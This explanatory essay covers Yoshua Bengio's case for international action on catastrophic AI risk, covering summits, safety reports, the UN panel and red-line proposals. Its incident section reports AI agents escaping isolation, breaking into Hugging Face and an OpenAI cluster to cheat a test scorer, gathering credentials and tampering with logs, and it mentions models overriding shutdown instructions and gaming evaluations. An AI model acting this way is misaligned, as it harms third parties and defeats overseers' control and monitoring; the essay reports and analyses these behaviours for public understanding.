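# Yoshua Bengio and other scientists' case for keeping catastrophic AI risk on the international agenda

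## What is the scientists' argument, and why did Bengio object to the Paris summit?

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and professor at the University of Montreal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and is the basis of today's AI. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), he is the most cited scientist alive. Since 2023 he has argued that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, could cause catastrophic harm, and that governments need to address this danger together.

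Bengio came to this view late. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he recalls thinking that superhuman AI was 20 to 100 years away and that there was little point in trying to prevent risks so remote. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, he cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the harmful uses of his own field's research. In March 2023 he co-signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful systems. Two months later, he and Hinton joined the heads of several AI companies in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, who had shared the prize with them and then worked for Meta, publicly disagreed with them.

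Besides Hinton, Bengio's most prominent allies are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They make their case in several forums. Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023) and in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and Delhi (February 2026). The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research, chaired by Bengio. Chinese and Western scientists also meet unofficially and agree on joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In August 2025, through resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring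 meeting of governments.

### The argument and its premises

Bengio has stated the argument many times and with varying emphasis. His essays of 2023 and 2024 together yield six premises:

1. The harm from advanced AI could be extreme, up to human extinction.
2. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of systems more capable than people.
3. Competition between companies, and between states, discourages caution.
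4. The harm would cross borders.
5. Nobody knows when such systems will arrive, and laws and treaties take years to put in place.
6. When the possible loss is this large, even a small chance of it justifies precautions.

Bengio concludes that states must act together, and must start before the danger is certain.

Much of the argument depends on the claim about control, which Bengio explains with a simple model in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Suppose developers give a system a main goal, G, and a safety instruction, S, in ordinary language. If the system can reach G without breaking S under any interpretation, there is no problem. If G and S conflict, the system has to look for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find an interpretation of S that fits the wording but not the intent, much as a company's lawyers find a loophole that saves its profits.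 Researchers call this gap between what developers intended and what a system pursues misalignment.

Self-preservation is the loophole that worries Bengio most. A system that keeps running has a better chance of reaching almost any long-term goal, so training it to reach goals may also unintentionally train it to resist being switched off. Someone could also give it that goal deliberately. Developers cannot easily check for this, because they design how a system learns but cannot see clearly what it has learned.

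On competition, Bengio points to fossil-fuel and drug companies, which took risks at other people's expense because it was profitable. An exchange at Davos in January 2025 illustrates this more directly. Bengio called AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks with little human supervision, "the most dangerous path". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed that agents needed safeguards, but he came close to making Bengio's own point when he said that companies were under pressure to build them. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* quoted him as saying, "People want for their systems to be agentic".

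The premise about borders rests on an analogy with computer viruses, which spread regardless of where they were written. Bengio (2023) adds in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that some jurisdictions will have weak rules or none, so even a country with strict laws would be exposed to other countries' mistakes.

The premises about control, competition, borders and slow lawmaking are empirical, so evidence could overturn them. A demonstrated method for controlling highly capable systems, for instance, would refute the claim that none exists. The size of the harm is also an empirical question, but it concerns the future, and Bengio concedes that nobody can model it quantitatively as scientists model the climate. He relies partly on surveys. *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (Bengio, 2024) cites a survey of nearly 3,000 researchers who had published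 machine-learning papers, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The premise about precaution is a judgement about how to act under uncertainty, so someone could accept all the others and still think the benefits of moving fast are worth the risk.

The 2023 *FAQ* contains a way of taking the forecast apart. Bengio asks readers to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation does not change much:

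- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately set it a catastrophic goal.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that leaves it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: existing defences will protect humanity even so.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

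where the middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. To take some purely illustrative numbers, a reader who puts A, B and C at 50% each and D at 90% arrives at a risk of about 4%. A reader who puts A, B and C at 10% and D at 99% arrives at about 0.02%, some two hundred times lower. Neither reader holds obviously absurd views on any single question, which may help explain why well-informed people end up so far apart. The answer is also very sensitive to D, the strength of existing defences, and there is little direct evidence about how those would fare against an opponent more capable than people.

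### The three threats

Bengio named three threats from AI in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026). Misuse means people deliberately use AI to do large-scale damage, such as when terrorists get a system's help with a biological weapon. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Concentration of power means a company, a government or a small group uses AI to dominate everyone else economically, politically or by force. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he treats misuse as a danger from weak actors and concentration of power as a danger from strong ones.

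The distinction matters because a remedy for one threat can make another worse. If governments allow only a few laboratories to work on the most dangerous models, misuse becomes harder, but those laboratories gain a great deal of power. A democracy that races to build the strongest AI may keep its adversaries from using it first, but its haste may make loss of control more likely. Bengio warned in 2024 that dealing with one of these risks and neglecting the others could be "a monumental mistake". This is a large part of why he wants international oversight rather than relying on the right country to win the race.

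### What happened in Paris

Governments had accepted much of this at Bletchley. Twenty-eight countries and governments, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that international cooperation was the best way to address it, as ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the summits were meant to put the science of frontier risk on a firmer footing, which led to the safety report, to give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and to build cooperation on risks that cross geopolitical divides. In Seoul, Bengio's panel presented an interim report, more companies brought frameworks, and the summit secured promises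 to develop concrete risk thresholds and tests of dangerous capabilities. The companies' commitments were voluntary.

France, the next host, renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its agenda to include innovation and economic opportunity. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then announced a €200 billion fund. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said, "The biggest risk could be missing out." His speech was typical of the mood described in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*. OpenAI executives told Axios that government leaders in private meetings cared more about getting data centres built than about safety. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

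Bengio presented the first full edition of the safety report at the École normale supérieure in Paris on February 6, four days before the main summit opened, according to The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). At the summit, the report got a side event in a back room, while companies and researchers discussed security threats and safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". A milder summit report on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, described Bengio's document as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules".

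The declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, has six priorities: access to AI, openness and trustworthiness, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international coordination. In a three-sentence paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments from those summits, and promised more work on information integrity and transparency. The text does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control, and it places no new obligation on the companies that build frontier models. Of Bengio's three threats, it includes only concentration of power, and only as a wish to avoid market concentration. The signatories did reaffirm their commitment to set up the UN panel that Bengio now co-chairs.

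Fifty-eight countries signed, including China and India, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, apparently for largely different reasons. The British government said that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Observers attributed the American refusal partly to the language on diversity and inclusion. RUSI also cites a report in The Times that Washington had wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the UN but not existential risk. Wildeford pointed out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines had signed at Bletchley but did not in Paris.

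Bengio wrote on X that science shows AI poses major risks on "a time horizon that requires world leaders to take them much more seriously", and that the summit "missed this opportunity". His complaint is as much about time as about substance. If treaties take years and nobody knows how many years are left, a summit devoted to investment uses up some of that time, and the investment itself speeds up the race. Russell was harsher, calling the draft's omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also spoke of a missed opportunity, but he wanted the next agenda to include the need for democracies to keep their lead, which is hard to reconcile with Bengio's view that the race is itself the problem.

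Just before the summit, Bengio shared a panel with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to London who now works at Tsinghua University. She thanked him for the "very, very long" safety report, whose Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages, and said she had not finished it, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. They disagreed over open source. Fu Ying argued that building AI in the open gave people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that the secrecy of the American giants made people nervous. Bengio replied that openness also left the technology open to criminals, but he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download, than in ChatGPT.

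Bengio's position on open release is less absolute than the exchange may have made it sound. In 2024 he thought it plausibly did more good than harm for the time being, because it let academics study the models. He worried about later systems, because a developer who has released a model's parameters cannot fix a vulnerability in the copies. Fu Ying acknowledged that "risky stuff occurs" when development is fast, and regretted that tension between the United States and China was hurting efforts to manage the danger.

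### Were the missing risks too speculative?

Some observers thought the Paris summit had the right priorities. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, calls the fear of AI escaping human control far-fetched. He says policymakers adopted the vague phrase "AI safety" because they were embarrassed to endorse that fear and afraid to dismiss it. He thinks this fear distracts from dangers that testers can examine now: non-experts building chemical or biological weapons, disinformation, and new kinds of cyberattack. The British and American safety institutes had tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. MacCarthy wanted that testing to continue, and thought Britain and the United States should have signed the summit's declaration to confirm the change of direction.

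The disagreement is narrower than the title implies. Weapons and cyberattacks fall under misuse, the first of Bengio's threats, and the Paris declaration contained nothing to address them either. MacCarthy rejects the threat of loss of control. Other critics object to the emphasis on the future in general. Alex Reisner, a journalist quoted in Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, complained that Bengio had talked about AI someday manipulating opinion without mentioning the fake videos that already do so.

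Bengio had published replies to most of this before the summit. He answers the charge of speculation by saying that most AI researchers, including him, failed to foresee ChatGPT, so confident predictions about what is far off have a poor record. He says the sceptics he has debated offer intuitions but no method for controlling even current systems. Given the stakes, he would put the burden of proof on those who see nothing to worry about.

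A related objection compares the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies acting on even a tiny probability. Bengio replies that the probabilities are not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. The losses need not be infinite either, since many lesser disasters would be bad enough to justify precautions. This reply seems right, but it relies on an estimate based on researchers' intuition, and Bengio says that such polls are not enough on their own to drive policy.

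Bengio rejects the claim that catastrophic risks distract from present harms, noting that nobody asks climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of the campaign against child labour. He argues that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones both want public oversight of AI and face the same industry lobby. That is a good answer for public debate, but a weaker one for a two-day summit with one declaration, where topics compete for space. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who shares Bengio's fears, concluded in his RUSI commentary that trying to steer the next summit back towards Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, and that frontier risks needed a separate and narrower process.

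The argument over whether these risks are speculative has since shifted. In February 2026 Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). By September, AI agents had escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks without being asked. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces this behaviour to how developers train such systems, first to imitate text by people who pursue goals and then to collect rewards by trial and error. He presents this explanation as a set of hypotheses, and infers from them that the misbehaviour could become more severe as capabilities grow. After those incidents it is hard to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, though the step from agents that cheat on their tasks to a catastrophe is still a forecast.

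## What evidence have the scientists put before governments?

Bengio's argument depends on empirical claims about what AI systems can do and how well people can control them. He has led two efforts to collect the evidence on those claims. The International AI Safety Report had editions in January 2025 and February 2026, and the UN Scientific Panel published its first report in July 2026. Both review existing research and do not recommend policies. In September 2026 the Panel published a study of an incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's computers. The incident is probably the most important single piece of evidence so far about loss of control, but people disagree sharply about what it means.

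### The first safety report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned the safety report. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had proposed it, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). About 100 experts contributed to the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), most of them not chosen by governments. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated one representative to an advisory panel, but Bengio and the independent experts had full discretion over the content.

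The IPCC, by contrast, has government delegates approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. This is slow, but a government cannot easily disown a text its own delegates approved. Bengio's team could work faster and did not have to bargain over wording, but governments were less committed to the result, because a country did not endorse any finding by nominating an adviser.

The scientists had firmer evidence for some risks than for others. Their evidence of misuse included documented cases of fraud and fake sexual images, as well as state-backed hackers experimenting with AI. Their evidence on biological weapons came from laboratory tests rather than attacks. They also described a global divide in AI research, with development concentrated in the United States, China and a few other rich countries, partly because few others could afford the computing power. Anyone could check this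 claim about the present by counting models and data centres.

Loss of control was the gravest and most contested risk, and in early 2025 it had the least direct evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* described broad agreement that AI systems at the time were not capable enough to escape human control, but opinion about the following years varied "greatly". According to The Guardian's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, some experts thought loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group gave it a modest probability but thought its severity warranted attention. Bengio told the newspaper that agents could not yet do the long-term planning that loss of control would require.

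### What changed in the 2026 edition

Bengio's team published two interim updates in late 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with developments in AI. The second, *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025), described how developers were using defence in depth, layering safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one would not be enough to cause harm.

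The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, partly to avoid duplicating the new UN Panel's work. The global research divide no longer has its own chapter, and neither does concentration of power, the third of Bengio's three threats. The report is therefore a better guide to misuse and loss of control than to his whole argument.

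The writers recorded several changes since the first edition:

- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.
- At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share probably remained below 10%.
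- Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.
- Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such measures remained voluntary.

The tests on biological weapons could not rule out a danger, so the companies acted as a precaution, but the tests did not show that the danger exists. The evidence on cyberattacks was more direct because AI companies had seen state-associated groups using their tools in real operations, though governments had to rely largely on the companies' own analyses.

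Perhaps the most awkward finding was that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release. This makes both reassuring and alarming results less reliable. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive data.

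Twenty-nine countries, still including China, nominated advisers this time. The United States, home to most of the companies whose models the report assesses, left. Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the new edition. The American government does not appear to have given a public reason, although the decision fits the attitude Vance had shown in Paris. The report still drew on American expertise, since many of its writers and advisers work at American universities, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts. But the government with the most power over frontier developers no longer had a representative in the process.

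Bengio both argues for action on catastrophic risk and chairs the review of the evidence for it, which invites suspicion of bias. The range of contributors offers some reassurance. Hinton, Russell and Yao were senior advisers, but so was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for his scepticism about claims of imminent superhuman AI. Narayanan's frequent co-author, Sayash Kapoor, was in the writing group.

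### The UN Panel's first report

The UN Panel has a broader remit and a stronger claim to speak for the whole world. Its members come from all five UN regions. The General Assembly appointed them, but they serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement, and being relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel covers only non-military AI, which leaves out some of the uses that worry governments most.

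The members assessed seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights, culture and child safety. The central warning on the Panel's page for the report is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". The members also restated the evidence dilemma more starkly, saying that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it only when acting no longer helps.

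The scientists wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. They cited laboratory experiments in which AI systems had overridden safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They also thought that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management could lead to catastrophe. Their example, quoted in The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust*, was of novices using AI for fraud, cyberattacks or misuse of biotechnology. The catastrophic risks they described therefore include human misuse of AI as well as machines escaping control.

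The Panel's statement is serious because the Panel also judged that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. The absence of a guarantee is a weaker finding on its own. Engineers have no scientific guarantee that an aircraft will not crash, but they do have well-tested methods and long records of failure rates.

The report also covers who benefits from AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a United Nations press release that the benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". In other places, he said, the technology could displace workers and leave communities dependent on systems that others had built without them in mind. Gill is a UN official, not a member of the Panel, but the adoption figures in the 2026 safety report are consistent with his view. The safety report concentrates on frontier risks, and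 the Panel complements it by considering those risks together with development and rights.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The Panel published its report on July 1, 2026. Within two weeks, AI agents had violated instructions outside the laboratory, in a much more vivid example than any experiment had provided.

In July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to break into software and bring back a code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined a days-long break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a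 platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt was on contract to it from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the way the task demands. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for a way to fool the automated scorer and searched Hugging Face's systems for clues to how it worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the test made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. In the following days, agents also obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A security alert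 on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the runs.

The Panel's brief came out on September 21, two days before Bengio addressed the Security Council. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio listed three conditions that researchers had long thought could together cause loss of control: the system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment does not stop it. He said that over the summer all three "came together in a real system, not a laboratory".

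There is good evidence that the agents had a misaligned goal, if "goal" means a pattern in their behavior. OpenAI had told them to use one specified weakness in the target software. They pursued a passing score by other means, and many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI traced part of this to training. During one training run, agents increasingly probed for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training process rewarded them for it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means collecting a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks to gather credentials and access for the group. This is a modest version of Bengio's fear that systems will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. But the agents were trying to pass a test rather than to survive,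 and there was no sign of a long-term plan.

The agents found and combined previously unknown security flaws, divided up the work, and reached results that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. But they also got in one another's way, and they never found a general method of fooling the scorer during the period METR investigated.

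OpenAI supplied the environment and ran the tests without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products. An internal team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of either. OpenAI later estimated that its monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

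Whether this amounted to loss of control depends on how strictly one applies the Panel's definition, which is essentially Bengio's. OpenAI failed to constrain the agents for at least eleven days, mostly because it had not understood what they were doing. It could stop them once it understood. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the page introducing the brief, the Panel calls the incident a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control, which seems about right.

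### How far the Panel goes beyond the case

The Panel's larger worry is agents more capable than these. It suggests they may be harder to monitor and better at finding loopholes, and that today's safeguards may fail once agents can understand and plan around them. The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

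One detail in METR's investigation supports the extrapolation. At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. Yet the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. OpenAI's monitors work largely by reading that reasoning, so its estimate that they would have caught the attack applies to agents that were not trying to hide from them. Agents that did try might be much harder to catch, though nobody observed this in July.

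The press release goes too far, however, when it says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Most of OpenAI's safeguards were not switched on in July, so they could not have failed. The main exception was the isolated environment, which OpenAI had tested beforehand and which the agents escaped through unknown flaws. The incident shows that isolation alone was not enough to hold agents of this ability. It is much weaker evidence about defence in depth, because few other safeguards were on.

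### Corporate failure or misalignment?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the Panel's interpretation. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". They say harmful shortcuts were the logical result because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly. In their view, calling this misalignment moves the blame from the company to the model. It also makes an ordinary failure of security and oversight look like a scientific mystery, which is good publicity for companies that want their products to seem powerful.

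They also object to the Panel's language. The brief has a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. Tucker and colleagues reply that the brief also compares agents' reasoning to a human psychological bias and describes agents as "willingly" accepting a sacrifice for the group. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, had made a similar complaint about the July report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026). He pointed out that the Panel's definition of AI left out the people who design the systems and set their objectives, whereas the IPCC says year after year that human activity is warming the planet.

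Part of the charge is unfair to the Panel, whose "default interpretation and immediate lesson" is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The disclaimer that Tucker and colleagues quote attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and the brief also discusses liability. The critics' complaint about emphasis is better supported, since the press release calls misaligned training the "more insidious and grave concern" and gives it more space than the overlooked security practices.

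METR's investigation cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI and METR agreed to leave out how well the safeguards worked and how training gave rise to the behaviour. The investigators also spent just six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had taken part in the attack. The findings still give some support to each side. The impossible tasks helped to drive the agents towards cheating, as Tucker and colleagues' account would predict. But the instructions had specified the permitted method, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined in anyway. It is hard to describe that as a system doing exactly what its builders intended, even if their training produced it.

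Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. But according to OpenAI, some agents declined and wrote that the others' actions were clearly unethical. A poorly secured environment made the attack possible, but it does not explain why some agents joined and others refused.

OpenAI's own account supports both explanations. The company admits that it missed early warnings and left safeguards off, and it also reports that training had reinforced cheating. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public products could cut the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is strong evidence for the critics' view that ordinary precautions matter. It is less reassuring for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at a time,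 because even rare failures will then occur, and in July one agent's message board drew in hundreds of others.

The two explanations are compatible. Misalignment describes how the agents behaved, and corporate failure explains much of why they behaved that way and why nobody stopped them sooner. A company that trains a misaligned model is still responsible for what the model does. METR also notes reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, which suggests the problem extends beyond one firm's carelessness, although Tucker and colleagues would take it as a sign that the whole industry is careless.

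The two sides' main disagreement is over remedies. Tucker and colleagues think that liability for corporate misbehaviour is already sufficient reason to act, and that it avoids relying on contested forecasts of catastrophe. That is persuasive for an incident like this one, which involved an identifiable company, an identifiable victim and a limited loss. According to the brief, however, liability becomes difficult when causes are hard to establish, when nobody has settled what reasonable care requires, or when the damage is more than a single firm could pay for. Those difficulties are greatest for the disasters that most concern Bengio, which might leave nobody able to compensate the victims.

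## What rules do they ask for, and how have states answered?

More than two years before the break-in at Hugging Face, Chinese and Western scientists proposed a ban on AI systems that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by themselves. They were meeting in Beijing in March 2024, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that states would prohibit in all circumstances:

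- No system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and take part.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

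The other four limits depend on the ban on deception, because a regulator cannot enforce a limit on a system that hides what it can do. The scientists wanted reliable tests for all five before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them. By July 2026 that deadline had probably passed for cyberattacks, although it is debatable whether the losses at Hugging Face were "serious".

### From red lines to safety cases

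The Beijing statement included a short plan for enforcing its red lines. Governments would register the most powerful models and training runs, and new multilateral institutions would have the means to stop anyone from crossing the red lines. Six months later, in Venice, the scientists worked out enforcement in more detail. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) takes its title from economics. Everyone benefits from a public good whether or not they pay for it, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others. The scientists made three proposals.

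Under the first, emergency preparedness, each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. Developers would register their models with it and report incidents to it. The authorities would agree on tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a planned response. An international body would bring the authorities together to prepare for a severe incident.

The second was a safety assurance framework. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be approaching a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors with access to the company's staff, systems and records would check the case. Monitoring would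 continue after release, and automated checks would shut a model down if it ran in conditions its safety case did not cover.

The third was research on verification, which means independently checking that a developer or state is following a rule. The scientists suggested audits, tamper-resistant software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. They wanted many governments and philanthropists to fund the work so that no single country would control the methods. In calling for this research, they acknowledged that nobody yet had the tools to police the rules they were proposing.

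Both statements rely on market access for enforcement. If a country let its companies train dangerous models unsupervised, international auditors would find that its rules fell short of the global standard, and other countries would close their markets to its AI products. The threat would matter a great deal to a company that earns much of its revenue abroad, but less to a state with a large home market. It would hardly affect military systems or open-weight models, which anyone can download without a sale.

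By the time IDAIS met in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists had become more concerned with misalignment and human control. The meeting's announcement named Hinton and Yao. The participants warned that some systems already showed signs of undermining their makers' control. They asked governments to require safety assurances from frontier developers, states to agree on verifiable red lines, and funders to invest in systems that are safe by design. They also wanted red lines to reflect both what a system can do and what it tends to do, whereas most of the Beijing list had covered only ability.

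### The Global Call

On September 22, 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, campaigners took the idea to a much wider public with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society manage the call, which urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are clear, verifiable and "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

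More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed the call at its launch. By mid-2026 the campaign counted more than 90 organisations and over 300 people, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories include Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Yao and Ressa, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

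The campaigners deliberately do not endorse any specific red line. They give examples, including child sexual abuse material and AI control of nuclear launches, but leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This choice probably explains much of the coalition's breadth, since someone worried about killer robots and someone worried about self-improving AI can sign the same text. But it also lets a government say it favours red lines without accepting any particular limit on its own companies.

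The campaigners say that participants in six workshops repeatedly identified the same six areas of concern: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is some evidence of agreement, although people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour them already. The campaigners also list US Vice President Vance among leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with what American officials have told the UN.

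### How far has the roadmap got?

The campaign published a set of complementary steps towards an agreement. By early December 2026 the record was as follows:

1. *Willing countries promote red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS.* This has partly happened. On September 22, 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put control of AI at the heart of the G20 when Britain leads it in 2027, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).
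2. *The UN Scientific Panel publishes a brief on clear and verifiable red lines.* The Panel did publish a brief in September, but its subject was misaligned agents and the Hugging Face incident. Its mandate not to prescribe policy makes a list of prohibitions awkward.
3. *States endorse initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026.* They did not.
4. *The Global Dialogue in Geneva produces a defined set in July.* Governments agreed on no such set.
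5. *By the end of 2026, the General Assembly invites negotiations, or willing states launch them.* No treaty negotiations had begun.

The campaign demands a working agreement by the end of 2026, but the last step of the roadmap is only to start negotiations by then, so even completing every step on time would have missed the deadline.

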